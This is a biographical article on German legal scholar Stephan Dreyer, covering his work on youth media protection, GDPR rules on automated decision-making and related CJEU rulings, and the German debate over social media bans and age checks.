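# Stephan Dreyer, media law researcher at the Hans-Bredow-Institut in Hamburg

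## Legal training, the Hans-Bredow-Institut and the protection of minors, to 2018

Stephan Dreyer is a German legal scholar who works on media law, mainly on the rules that protect children and young people in the media. He has been a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research | Hans-Bredow-Institut (HBI) in Hamburg since 2002 and is now its Senior Researcher in Media Law and Media Governance. He has also written on automated decisions under EU data protection law, disinformation, and AI services that give people information. He and his HBI colleague Claudia Lampert head a research group on growing up with digital media. In 2026 he published a book on the protection of minors.

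The HBI employs lawyers alongside communication scholars. Its submission to the German states, *Stellungnahme zum JMStV-E* (Leibniz-Institut für Medienforschung, 2022), describes the institute's role in media policy as conceptual work, legal opinions and empirical research. Much of Dreyer's output consists of such reports and opinions for governments and parliaments, usually written with co-authors.

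### From an IT job to a research post

Dreyer studied law at the University of Hamburg and specialised in information and communication law, according to the institute's profile page, *Dr. Stephan Dreyer*, dated 24 September 2026. An internship in a law firm put him off practising law, because he preferred working out joint solutions to arguing. According to a podcast portrait by the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, he came to research by accident when he was looking for a student job and applied to the HBI as an IT administrator. Wolfgang Schulz, the media lawyer who directs the institute, learned that he was studying law and hired him as a legal assistant instead.

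The portrait gives no date for this. The research post began in 2002. The authority record *Dreyer, Stephan* in IxTheo, a bibliographic database for theology, has the same year but cites the HBI's website, so it is not independent confirmation.

*Regulierte Selbstregulierung als Form modernen Regierens* (Schulz and Held, May 2002), an HBI study for the federal government's commissioner for culture and media, takes its account of the law in Malaysia and Canada from a research report by Dreyer. Dreyer then worked on the HBI's 2007 evaluation of the German youth protection system, which Schulz led. The two later wrote a report on the same subject with colleagues for a Swiss federal office. Schulz's publication list at HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, includes a 2022 chapter on European media law by Dreyer, Matthias C. Kettemann, Schulz and T. J. Seipp.

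### How Germany protects minors in the media

The 2002 study examined regulated self-regulation, an idea that runs through Dreyer's later work. Schulz and Held used the term for self-regulation that fits into a framework set by the state or rests on a legal basis, a mixture of the state issuing and enforcing commands itself and leaving an industry alone. They credited Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, then a judge at the Federal Constitutional Court, with bringing the term into German legal debate. The approach appealed for practical reasons, because legislation was losing its power to steer fast-changing industries, yet some aims, including the protection of minors, were too important to leave to the market.

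Germany built this idea into its law in 2003, when two statutes took effect. The federal Youth Protection Act (Jugendschutzgesetz) covered cinema films and physical media such as DVDs and game discs. The Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag, a treaty among the states, covered broadcasting and online services. The states last amended the treaty in December 2025 (Dreyer 2026, *Zwischen KI-Regelwerk und Regelungslücke*), but this section describes the system as it stood up to 2018.

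The treaty sorts content by severity. It bans some content outright and permits some only in closed groups of adults. The largest and most disputed class is content that could impair the development of children below a certain age. Providers may distribute this content if they keep that age group away from it. They can do so by showing it only late in the evening, putting a technical barrier in front of it, or giving it an age label that filter software can read.

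Public authorities set the guidelines, and recognised self-regulation bodies handle the daily business. The FSM does so for online services, the FSF for television and the USK for video games. A commission of the state media authorities, the KJM, supervises these bodies and checks that they stay within their discretion. According to von Gottberg's *Die Freiwillige Selbstkontrolle Fernsehen (FSF) wurde vor 30 Jahren gegründet*, the broadcasters' own youth protection officers had to judge every television premiere before the FSF began work in April 1994. The authorities could object only afterwards, sometimes with heavy fines.

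The federal and state governments commissioned the HBI to find out whether the new system worked. *Analyse des Jugendmedienschutzsystems* (Brunn, Dreyer and colleagues, 2007) reported the results. Dreyer summarised them four years later, writing that those involved had accepted the system and grown into their roles, but that the division of labour had gaps. The KJM had no right to demand information from the bodies it supervised, and its only sanction for poor performance was to withdraw their recognition. A companion survey by the Munich institute JFF found that people knew some of the rules without understanding what they meant, and approved of them mainly for other people. The best-known labels were the oldest, the age ratings on cinema films and DVDs.

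### The 2011 paper

In 2010 an attempt to amend the treaty failed after a heated public debate. According to the Hans-Bredow-Institut, Dreyer gave evidence on 4 May 2011 at a hearing of the Hessian state parliament's main committee on what should come next. The written version is Dreyer (2011), *Entwicklungspfade für ein netzwerkgerechtes Jugendmedienschutzrecht*, roughly "paths towards a law of youth protection suited to networks".

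Dreyer began with the constitution because it both requires and limits the protection of minors. The right to develop one's personality freely obliges the state to protect minors from media that would disturb that development, so the legislature may not give up on regulation merely because the internet makes it hard. The state must weigh this duty against parents' right to bring up their children, adults' freedom to inform themselves, and providers' freedom of expression and of occupation. The constitution also bans censorship absolutely, so no law may require people to submit content to a state body for review before they publish it. Dreyer concluded that the state has to optimise the balance between protection and these other rights rather than keep increasing protection.

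Media literacy could not provide this protection either, because a video that violates someone's dignity harms that person just as much however competent its viewers are.

The law on protecting minors was written for media made by professionals and watched on a family television set. By 2010, according to a survey Dreyer cited, 52 per cent of Germans aged 12 to 19 had their own internet access and 71 per cent used social networks at least several times a week. They made content as well as watching it, often out of their parents' sight. Devices had also blurred the legal categories, so a game on a DVD with online functions could fall under federal law, state law or both.

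For the short term, Dreyer looked at age labels. No filter program had won official recognition by 2011, mainly because the candidates blocked too many harmless pages. The failed amendment would have let providers meet their duties by labelling their own content, in the hope that enough labels would make the filters reliable. Critics asked how labelling could remain voluntary once filters hid unlabelled pages, and amateur site owners feared legal warning letters. Dreyer thought most of that fear unfounded but did not dismiss it, because people who fear a law may stop publishing regardless of what it requires, though he gave no evidence that anyone had.

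Dreyer continued to work on age labels for years afterwards. An earlier version of his profile, the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Stephan Dreyer* (2024), lists him as chair of a task force on machine-readable age ratings in the CEO Coalition, a European industry initiative, from 2011 to 2014. From 2014 to 2016 he coordinated MIRACLE, an EU-funded pilot project that developed a common data format for such ratings. The institute reports that the project proved the format technically feasible, but this does not show whether providers and parents would use it.

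The longer-term part of the paper consists mostly of questions that Dreyer wanted politicians to settle before they drafted anything. Should the law deal only with harmful content, or also with what people do to each other online? Should it protect teenagers who go looking for unsuitable material, or concentrate on those who stumble upon it? And whom should it bind? The treaty placed duties on the "provider", a word that did not fit search engines, video portals and access companies well. In his boldest suggestion, Dreyer proposed considering graded responsibility for anyone with organisational, institutional or technical control over a piece of content, including the power to delete it. He did not work out what each grade would require, so an authority could not yet have applied the idea as a rule.

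### Deciding without knowing: the doctoral thesis

In 2011 Dreyer also called for continuous monitoring of what minors use and what services offer them. His doctoral thesis deals with decisions that have to be made without such knowledge. Nomos published it in 2018 as *Entscheidungen unter Ungewissheit im Jugendmedienschutz* ("Decisions under uncertainty in the protection of minors in the media").

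A decision to restrict a film or website rests on a forecast of how seeing it will affect the development of children of a certain age. Research on media effects cannot supply that forecast on its own, because its findings describe tendencies under particular conditions, while the decision concerns one work and many different children. The decision also requires value judgments, because the constitution prescribes no model personality against which to measure harm.

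Dreyer distinguishes this gap from uncertainty about what effects a rule will have. Even a legislature that knew exactly which content was harmful would not know whether providers would comply with its rule, whether teenagers would get round the barrier, or whether parents would switch on the filter. Someone who faces either gap can try to learn more, decline to decide, decide within their own discretion, pass the decision to someone else, or design a procedure that makes up for some of the missing knowledge.

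The thesis's central point is that who is deciding determines which of these is available. The legislature has the most room. It can use deliberately vague terms, experiment, and order a later evaluation, as long as it does not restrict rights too much or protect children too little. An authority can seldom decline to decide, and German courts normally review its decisions in full. Discretion that is exempt from full review needs a basis in statute, a constitutional reason and a more demanding procedure. The treaty gives self-regulation bodies their discretion, and the KJM's guidelines narrow it in advance. But once such a body has decided, its discretion limits what the KJM can do.

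In an invented case, a German website posts an uncut video of a real street fight with a commentary on self-defence. A parent complains that it will brutalise twelve-year-olds, and the site replies that it is educational.

The states' parliaments approved a treaty with a general phrase, "content that can impair development". They left others to apply it because they did not know what content would need to be judged, and no parliament has ever considered this video.

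If the site is a member of the FSM, the FSM's examiners must make the forecast. They might conclude that the commentary gives sixteen-year-olds enough distance from the violence but that younger children would notice only the blows. They could then allow the video for viewers aged 16 and over, with an age barrier or late-evening access.

The KJM might disagree and think the video suitable only for adults. Its own published criteria (KJM, 2022) also require weighing child protection against the freedoms of providers and audiences, and two careful panels can reach different conclusions. But the KJM could act against the site only if it showed that the FSM had overstepped the legal limits of its discretion, for instance by ignoring the commentary altogether. The site loses this protection if the video belongs to the class that the treaty bans outright.

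If the site is not a member of any such body, the KJM makes the forecast itself, and the site can challenge it in court. How far judges may then replace the KJM's forecast with their own was disputed for years. The article *Zum Beurteilungsspielraum der KJM bei der Bewertung von Jugendmedienschutzfragen* (2010) treats the question as open, although other writers had presented it as settled. Who makes the final decision about the same video, on the same thin evidence about its effects, can therefore depend on whether its provider has joined an association. Dreyer's analysis explains who decides in doubtful cases, but it takes empirical research to establish whether their forecasts about children are sound.

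### Posts in the system under study

Dreyer also sits on the bodies that make these decisions. The HBI's pages document each post for the dates below, but he may have held some for much longer.

| Body | Dreyer's role | Date of record | What the body decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSM | Legal spokesperson of the complaints committee and the expert commission | September 2026 | The committee rules on complaints about online content; the commission gives expert opinions on services and safeguards |
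| FSF | Chair of the board of trustees | September 2026 | The FSF rates television programmes; the trustees supervise its examinations |
| USK | Legal expert on the advisory board | Term 2026–2028 | The board sets the USK's statutes and its criteria for rating games |
| USK | Chair of the Appeals Committee; expert at USK.online | September 2026 | The committee decides disputes over age ratings; the experts assess online games and services |
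| klicksafe | Member of the advisory board | September 2026 | It rates no content; klicksafe informs the public about online safety, and the board advises it |
| "Information Technology and Law Series" (Asser/Springer) | Member of the editorial board | September 2026 | The editors oversee which books appear in the series |

IxTheo's record, based on the HBI's website in March 2024, already lists Dreyer on both FSM committees. The January 2026 version of his profile lists him as an ordinary trustee of the FSF and an ordinary member of the USK's appeals body, so his two chairmanships appear to be recent. According to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Stephan Dreyer Appointed to Expert Commission*, he also belongs to an expert commission in an FSF and FSM pilot project overseen by the KJM, for which he develops and runs tests of automated and AI-supported content-rating systems.

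This record includes no university teaching, and the HBI's profile mentions no lectureship or chair. The talks the institute lists were single events, such as one in Bern in 2008 on the German system and one in Lugano in November 2018 on the subject of the thesis.

Dreyer therefore studies self-regulation and takes part in it. Taking part teaches him things about how panels reason that he could not learn from statutes alone, but it also gives him a stake in the system's reputation. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Stephan Dreyer on the USK Advisory Board* lists 15 members, including representatives of the games trade association, Nintendo and the developer Wooga, as well as ministries, churches and the KJM. This context is relevant when Dreyer defends the discretion of such bodies. In the 2011 paper, at least, he does not seem to be arguing their case. He found it striking that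 the KJM could not demand information from self-regulators, and he objected to a clause in the failed amendment that would have recognised the USK automatically, without a prior check by the KJM.

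## The 2018 study of automated decisions under EU data protection law

Dreyer and Schulz (2018), in *Was bringt die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung für automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme?*, examined how far the GDPR could protect people from the risks of automated decision-making (ADM). They concluded that it would help individuals to some extent but do little for groups or for society. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private German foundation, commissioned the report and published it in April 2018, a month before the GDPR began to apply. An English edition, *The General Data Protection Regulation and Automated Decision-making* (Dreyer and Schulz, 2019), followed in January 2019.

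No court had yet interpreted the regulation, so they worked from its text and from legal commentaries. They warned that authorities and judges would have to settle what many of its vaguer terms meant.

### Individuals, groups and society

Dreyer and Schulz first identified who can be harmed. Individuals have an interest in autonomy, personality rights and fair treatment. Groups, such as ethnic minorities, have an interest in not suffering discrimination. Society has an interest in pluralism, which suffers if a few systems make most of the decisions in some area of life. The categories overlap, and the chance to take part in social life matters for all three.

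The foundation's foreword to the study illustrates the difference with the case of Kyle Behm, an American student with bipolar disorder who applied for temporary jobs in shops. Several companies rejected him without an interview, despite excellent references, because software had screened him out after a psychological test. Behm had an interest in a fair hearing, and other applicants with mental illnesses had an interest in a test that did not exclude them as a group. Because the companies' software all reached the same result, he could not simply try the next employer.

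Each interest calls for a different remedy. Explaining and correcting a single decision can help the individual. Protecting a group requires examining and changing the whole system, and protecting pluralism requires making sure that different systems remain in use.

Dreyer and Schulz also found it odd that the EU had applied the usual tools of data protection law to automated decisions. Those tools regulate how companies handle data, but most of the harm from automated decisions comes from the decision that follows. Nobody had checked whether the tools would work for this different problem.

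### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Dreyer and Schulz read it as a general prohibition despite this wording, because its later paragraphs list exceptions and attach conditions to them. The EU's 1995 data protection directive already contained a similar rule, which had hardly any effect in practice.

The prohibition applies only if three conditions are met. The system must process personal data, which excludes anonymised data. It must reach its decision without human intervention. The decision must also have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

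Software that only ranks people or recommends an outcome is therefore still allowed if a human makes the final decision. Dreyer and Schulz added that this human must have a real opportunity to decide against the recommendation, since a purely formal role would not count. But they could not say when a step in a longer process becomes a "decision" in the legal sense.

The threshold for significant effects was also unclear. Refusing someone a contract normally leaves their legal position unchanged, but it can still be a significant impairment, and so can charging them a higher price. Dreyer and Schulz looked mainly at how much was at stake and how long the effect lasted. They pointed out that this test considers one decision at a time. If many systems repeatedly put the same person at a slight disadvantage, the total harm may be considerable even though no single decision crosses the threshold.

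Many of the remaining decisions fall under the exceptions. A company may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents.

Dreyer and Schulz distrusted the contract exception because the stronger party usually drafts the contract and can more or less word it so that an automated decision becomes necessary. They wanted the company to show why the particular contract required one, and disagreed with some lawyers who thought it enough that both sides wanted a quick deal.

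They expected consent to matter most in practice. It must cover both the automated decision and the use of the data, but people often agree without much thought or because they have no alternative. With consent, a company may also use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. They therefore expected automated decisions to become part of everyday life, despite a rule that appears to ban them.

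### The job applicant and the borrower

The Bertelsmann Stiftung's summary, *Monitoring algorithmic systems will need more than the EU’s GDPR* (2019), illustrates the rule's limits with two cases.

In one example, an employer's software rejects applicants before a recruiter looks at their documents. The software uses personal data and no human takes part. The applicants had no legal right to the job, but losing the chance to get it is serious, and the GDPR's preamble lists online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Article 22 therefore applies. The employer needs one of the exceptions, must tell applicants about the system and its logic, and usually must let them ask for a human review.

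In the other case, a bank's software assesses a borrower and recommends refusal, and an employee signs the letter. If the employee was free to decide otherwise, a human made the decision on the 2018 reading, and Article 22 does not apply. The bank does not have to disclose that it used such software. The borrower may be no better off than the applicant, because people often adopt a recommendation without questioning it.

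The summary's claim that the GDPR does not apply to the bank is too broad. According to Dreyer and Schulz, the special rules on automated decisions do not apply, but the bank must still follow the general rules on personal data.

Whether a decision counts as automated therefore depends on how free the employee really is, and data protection law alone does not determine that. Dreyer and Schulz gave the example of an employee who would be held liable for a bad loan and so has good reason to follow the software, whatever the job description allows. A data protection authority can investigate how free the employee was, but the borrower cannot tell from the letter.

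### The "logic involved" and the right to a human

A company that lawfully uses a fully automated system must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" before it collects their data, and again if they ask later. Lawyers disagreed widely about what this phrase required. Some read it as a duty to disclose the source code and some as a duty to use only explainable systems, while others thought an abstract description of methods and criteria was enough. German case law had entitled people to less information. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice held that someone with a credit score could learn which data went into it but not how the agency calculated it.

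Dreyer and Schulz distinguished between the two moments. Before data collection, there is no decision to explain yet, so the company can only describe the system in general terms, including the data it uses and the possible outcomes.

An international debate about a "right to explanation" concerned what the company must tell people after a decision. Peter Gola's commentary on the GDPR limited the duty to the data and some formal details, while Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman read the regulation as giving people a right to the reasons for an individual decision. Dreyer and Schulz took a position in between, arguing that the company must explain how its model reached the result in the individual case, including how much weight each factor had, but need not justify the weights or the result. A lender, for instance, would have to disclose that a recent change of address counted heavily against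 an applicant, but would not have to defend treating it as a bad sign.

Even this is limited, because companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their methods secret and the law requires explanations that an average user can understand, which rules out most of the technical detail an expert would want. Information also protects people only if they notice it, understand it, consider it relevant and act on it. Dreyer and Schulz cited research in behavioural economics to argue that people often don't do all of this.

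They had more confidence in the right to human intervention. The company must arrange its procedure so that a person can reconsider the case and consider circumstances the software missed. This person needs the authority to overturn the result and enough information about how it was reached. But the applicant gains only a new decision, which may be the same as the old one.

Some lawyers wanted to reserve this review for unusual cases, because otherwise the exceptions to the ban would be pointless. Dreyer and Schulz saw a practical problem with this restriction, since people who know little about a system can hardly show that it misjudged them. They argued that if it applied, the company's explanation would at least have to let an impartial outsider recognise an unusual case.

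### Why discrimination against a group stays hidden

If a recruitment test rejects 60% of applicants with a certain illness and 30% of others, each rejected applicant can find out what counted against them personally, but not the two rates. Calculating those rates requires the results of many applicants and knowledge of who has the illness. A human reviewer may reverse one rejection without changing the test. According to the foreword, Behm learned about the software only from a friend who worked at one of the companies.

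The study's central argument holds up well. Detecting discrimination against a group requires comparing many cases, but the rights in the GDPR provide information only about individual ones. Banning companies from using sensitive data would not solve the problem either, since other data may correlate with the same sensitive characteristics.

The GDPR does oblige companies to look for faults themselves. Before they use an ADM system covered by Article 22, they must carry out a data protection impact assessment, which examines the technology and the organisation around it for risks to people's rights. Formally these are individual rights, but a fault that disadvantages a group violates the rights of many individuals at once, so a careful company has a reason to look for it. However, the assessment stays inside the company.

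Data protection authorities, however, may enter premises, demand documents and inspect programs and databases, and nobody has to simplify the material for them. Dreyer and Schulz thought the prospect of such audits would make companies more careful, if the authorities had enough staff. An authority could also discover discrimination against a group this way. But it could not order changes merely because, say, every bank had bought the same software. It could only warn the public in general terms, without naming companies that had broken no law.

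The study's conclusion that the GDPR allows no independent examination of a system therefore needs some qualification. Researchers and civil society groups have no right of access, but the authorities do. To examine systems for discrimination, the authorities mainly need more staff and a clear mandate.

### The remedies of 2018

Dreyer and Schulz proposed some changes that would not require new legislation. Authorities may publish a list of data processing operations that need an impact assessment, and they could add software that merely prepares human decisions. This would cover the bank in the example, though the study did not examine whether the burden would be reasonable for small firms. Industries could also draw up codes of conduct and have accredited bodies monitor compliance. Dreyer knew this model, called regulated self-regulation, from the protection of minors.

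Beyond data protection law, they considered letting independent experts inspect a system's data and source code under a strict duty of secrecy, as courts do in closed proceedings. This would protect trade secrets, but the public would learn about the findings only indirectly, and the experts might interfere with the work of the data protection authorities. They thought making companies publish everything would be disproportionate.

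Experts can also test a system without looking inside, by sending it many invented cases and inferring its rules from the results. In the recruitment example, they could submit pairs of applications that differ in a single respect. Companies would have to provide a technical interface, and the study left open who would pay.

Dreyer and Schulz were drawn to consumer and competition law because it works faster, as consumer associations and competitors can take a company to court without waiting for an authority. But these plaintiffs, too, usually know only individual cases, and German law then had no class action that would have given them a better overview. It has moved in this direction since 2023, when consumer associations gained the right to sue for redress on behalf of many people.

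Competition law also includes rules against monopolies, which might help keep a variety of systems in use. Dreyer and Schulz considered this a weak tool because many companies develop their software in-house and the market is hard to define. Media law could require platforms to ensure diversity or avoid discrimination when they select news, but such duties would concern the selection itself and reveal little about how the software works.

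None of these ideas amounted to a draft law. Dreyer and Schulz doubted whether data protection law should protect society's interests at all, because it was already strained by goals it was not designed for.

Dreyer and Schulz repeated this view a year later in *The GDPR and algorithmic decision-making* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2019), a summary for specialists in international law. They added that the GDPR had limited potential as a model for international standards where interests beyond the individual are concerned. They did not themselves make the comparison with the judgments and laws discussed below, which came later.

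### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 on 7 December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) noted. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

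Under Dreyer and Schulz's 2018 reading of Article 22, SCHUFA had a good case. They had written that the article does not cover a system if someone other than its user processes the data, and that it exempts software that prepares a human decision. The CJEU instead interpreted "decision" broadly and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time an applicant had a low score.

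The judges wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, could not explain it.

The judgment supersedes the study on this point and changes the analysis of the borrower example. If the bank buys its score from an agency and nearly always refuses loans when the score is low, the employee's signature no longer keeps the score outside Article 22. But if the employee weighs the score alongside other factors and often departs from it, the old reading still applies. The ruling narrows the exemption for preparatory software without abolishing it. It may also matter well beyond credit, as Hamburg's data protection commissioner drew a parallel with AI systems that prepare decisions the same day, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg* (2023).

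On another point, the CJEU held, as Dreyer and Schulz had argued, that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

Under the ruling, a credit agency needs one of the exceptions, and the referring court seriously doubted that the German provision on scoring was good enough, because it regulated only the use of scores and not their calculation. In 2024 the federal government proposed a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act to cover both. The bill would have barred agencies from using sensitive data, people's names or data from social networks, and required them to disclose the most influential criteria. It lapsed when the Bundestag's term ended in 2025. Dreyer and Schulz had suggested in 2018 that member states could use the GDPR's opening clauses to set stricter rules, but warned that this would fragment European law.

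### What a company has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU addressed the "logic involved". A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The firm that had calculated her score told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

The CJEU held that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Giving her an algorithm is not enough, because she could not understand it.

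The judgment largely confirms the position of Dreyer and Schulz, who called for more than an abstract description but less than disclosure of the code. They had also argued that a mathematical formula would be precise but useless to most people. The judgment goes a little further because the explanation must enable the customer to challenge the decision as well as understand it.

The CJEU has also weakened the argument from secrecy. Dreyer and Schulz treated trade secrets as a limit on what a company has to disclose, which left companies plenty of room to judge for themselves. According to the CJEU, a company that claims secrecy must now submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. This review resembles the confidential inspection that Dreyer and Schulz had proposed, but it serves one person's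 claim and does not examine the system for discrimination.

According to the CJEU, an expert in the Austrian proceedings wanted the firm to supply the formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's, all calculated by the same rule, to check the firm's account. Detecting discrimination would require a comparison of this kind, together with information about who belongs to which group.

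### The AI Act and the reform of Article 22

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses several of the gaps that Dreyer and Schulz identified. It classes AI systems for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 86 lets people demand an explanation if an organisation bases a decision with serious effects on the output of such a system, even if a human made the final decision. The borrower would therefore have a right that they lacked under the 2018 reading of the GDPR.

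Article 27 of the Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, including which groups it is likely to affect and what harm it might do to them. This comes closer to the protection of groups that the study found missing. But the duty applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, so it does not cover an ordinary private employer with recruitment software. The Act also does not give outside researchers a general right to inspect these systems. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

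In the same month the Commission also proposed to rewrite Article 22. Its draft replaces the prohibition with a statement of when automated decisions are allowed. It would also let companies rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision just as well. Dreyer and Schulz, who distrusted this exception, had argued in 2018 that a company should have to show why a contract requires automation. That argument will be hard to maintain if the EU adopts the Commission's wording.

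## Children on platforms and the dispute over a social media ban, 2022 to 2026

In December 2022 Dreyer and two HBI colleagues, Sünje Andresen and Neda Wysocki, argued that rating individual pieces of content by age does not work when the danger comes from other users. When a platform adds a chat function, the messages adults might use to approach a twelve-year-old have not been written yet, so they cannot be rated.

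Newer laws require platforms to take precautions. Germany's Youth Protection Act has done so since 2021, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) since February 2024. Article 28 of the DSA requires online platforms accessible to minors to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. Under Articles 34 and 35, very large platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including those to children. Companies can largely choose how to meet these requirements.

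Dreyer, Andresen and Wysocki thought this suited a field that changes quickly. But they expected enforcement to be difficult, since a company cannot be sure when it has done enough and an authority will struggle to prove that it has not. Many precautions also help only if children and parents use them. They also raised a problem that came up again in the debate about bans. Rules that depend on a user's age require services to recognise minors, which means checking adults too, and children may face new dangers if someone misuses the information that identifies them as minors.

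Stapf, Dreyer, Laura Schelenz, Andresen and Jessica Heesen (2023) wrote about the DSA and children's rights for SIKID, a federally funded project on the risks of interaction online.

Claudia Lampert, who heads the research group with Dreyer, also leads the HBI's research on health communication. Their colleague Kira Thiel wrote her dissertation on how adolescents cope with bad experiences online, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research. Dreyer, Lampert and Thiel studied how German-language commercial profiles on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube present babies and toddlers up to age five. An age limit for accounts would not help these children, because they appear in content that their families publish for money and don't need accounts of their own.

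### Why Germany cannot ban under-16s on its own

Australia barred under-16s from the large platforms in December 2025. By February 2026, the Social Democrats in the Bundestag were calling for a minimum age of 14 and the Christian Democrats (CDU) in Schleswig-Holstein for 16, according to Science Media Center Germany's *Regulierung sozialer Medien* (2026), the transcript of a press briefing at which Dreyer spoke. Leibniz-HBI lists about a dozen of his interviews and other contributions on the subject from late January to mid-March alone.

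His legal argument begins with the DSA, an EU regulation that conclusively settles platforms' duties towards minors. If the Bundestag ordered TikTok to exclude everyone under 16, EU law would take precedence and the German statute would not apply. Dreyer thought politicians knew this. The European Commission was reminding governments of it almost weekly, and the Bundestag's own research service had written two opinions on the narrow limits of national law.

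The country-of-origin principle would hinder a German social media ban even if the DSA did not. Under it, an online service is mainly subject to the law of the EU member state where it is based. At an earlier briefing (Science Media Center Germany, *Soziale Medien*, 2025), Dreyer explained that Germany can bind providers in Germany and outside the EU, but that the platforms in question have their European headquarters in Dublin.

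It was also unclear which services a ban would cover. Dreyer pointed out in Leibniz-HBI's *Social Media Ban Only Possible at EU Level* (2025) that the term "social media" in the EU includes online marketplaces and app stores.

Some governments looked for ways around the DSA. In January 2026 the French National Assembly passed a bill that placed no direct duty on platforms but declared their contracts with under-15s void, which would have given them a strong reason to check ages. In Leibniz-HBI's *France Moves toward Stricter Social Media Regulations* (2026), Dreyer called this a circumvention but left it to the CJEU to decide whether it was unlawful. He thought the Greek approach was smarter: a government app on the child's phone or tablet blocks social media for under-15s, and platforms have to do nothing. A state could also penalise parents or children without contradicting the DSA, but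 Dreyer did not think such ideas belonged in the discussion.

He saw the national proposals mainly as an attempt to pressure Brussels. In Leibniz-HBI's *Social Media*, a summary of a podcast from September 2025, he accepted that the EU itself could introduce a ban, for instance by reforming the DSA. The precedence of the DSA and the country-of-origin principle only determine who may legislate, so an EU law would remove both obstacles.

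### Whether a ban would be proportionate

The EU must also respect the principle of proportionality. A ban must pursue a legitimate aim, be capable of achieving it, and be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work equally well. Its restriction of rights must also not outweigh the protection it provides. Dreyer accepted that a ban would pursue a legitimate aim but questioned whether it would meet the other requirements.

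He expected many teenagers to get round a ban. When some countries closed pornography sites to minors, users turned to VPNs, which make a device appear to be in another country.

As a milder measure, he wanted the law to tackle risky design, such as endless scrolling and personalised feeds, as well as late-night use. If a girl watches one beauty video after another, the algorithm could show her something else or limit her time. In June 2025 he also suggested that every network offer a basic account, open to all ages, without risky functions or unsuitable content. Only users who wanted more, such as direct contact with strangers, would have to prove that they were 14, 16 or 18. This would still require age checks, but a child who failed one could keep using the basic account.

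Dreyer weighed the protection a ban would give teenagers against what they would lose, because they use social media to find information, express opinions and keep up friendships. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had dismissed the idea of introducing children to social media gradually, saying that primary school pupils would then have to be given alcohol. Dreyer replied that alcohol does not serve as a means of communication.

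It is uncertain how much harm a ban could prevent. At the February briefing, the psychologist Christian Montag, of the University of Macau, said that meta-analyses find almost no link between time spent on social media and satisfaction with life. But this average may hide real effects. In Dutch studies that asked people how they felt shortly after using social media, many noticed no change, while one group felt worse and another better.

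Montag had belonged to a working group of the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, that recommended stricter rules as a precaution. Dreyer agreed, in line with his doctoral thesis, that a legislature may act on signs of harm before there is proof. But he objected that a precautionary ban must still be proportionate, and that rules on design would reduce the dangers at least as effectively.

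Much of his argument depends on that comparison, which is hard to test. Montag explained that researchers cannot measure what a single design feature does to users because platforms have largely closed their data to them. Dreyer's confidence in design rules is therefore based on evidence about as limited as the evidence for a ban.

He also predicted that a ban would leave some children worse off. Platforms could switch off their protections for young users on the ground that no young users were left. Children who got in anyway might not tell an adult if someone harassed them, because they would know they had broken a rule. Others might move to services with fewer safeguards.

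The worry about asking for help is plausible whatever the companies do. The worry about lost protections is weaker if the limit is 16, because Article 28 would still apply to 16- and 17-year-olds, who are also minors. Platforms would have to keep safeguards for them, though perhaps not the ones designed for 13-year-olds.

### How platforms could check ages

A platform that has to keep children out must also check adults' ages. Germany has had rules for such checks since 2002, and Dreyer said in 2025 that the KJM and the FSM had approved more than 100 systems under them.

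Some of these systems only estimate the user's age, from a camera image of the face, the voice or browsing history. Estimation is quick but imprecise, so operators add a safety margin. A service for adults might admit only people whose estimated age is over 25, and a 20-year-old would then have to prove her age another way.

Other systems check a document. Someone who holds an identity card up to a webcam reveals their name and date of birth just to prove that they are old enough. Anja Lehmann, who holds the chair for identity management at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, told the February briefing that people can also fool such checks.

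Lehmann preferred digital wallets and works part-time on the one the EU is developing. The user stores an official credential on a phone. When a platform asks, the wallet confirms only that the user is above the age limit, and a cryptographic signature shows that the answer is genuine. Two platforms cannot tell that they have dealt with the same person. The authority that issued the credential could still identify the user if it saw the proof, but Lehmann said that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would prevent this.

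In a February 2026 commentary, Dreyer mocked age checks as "the regulatory Swiss Army knife of 2026". He argued that their three goals, effectiveness, privacy and ease of use, conflict, so nobody can maximise all of them at once. This describes the available methods fairly well. Face estimation is easy to use but imprecise, and it requires a picture of the face. The wallet is much better on precision and privacy, but adults and teenagers alike need an official document and have to set the wallet up first. It also can't stop a teenager from borrowing an older sibling's identity or using a VPN. According to Dreyer, a large Australian trial also found no single good solution and recommended keeping several methods available.

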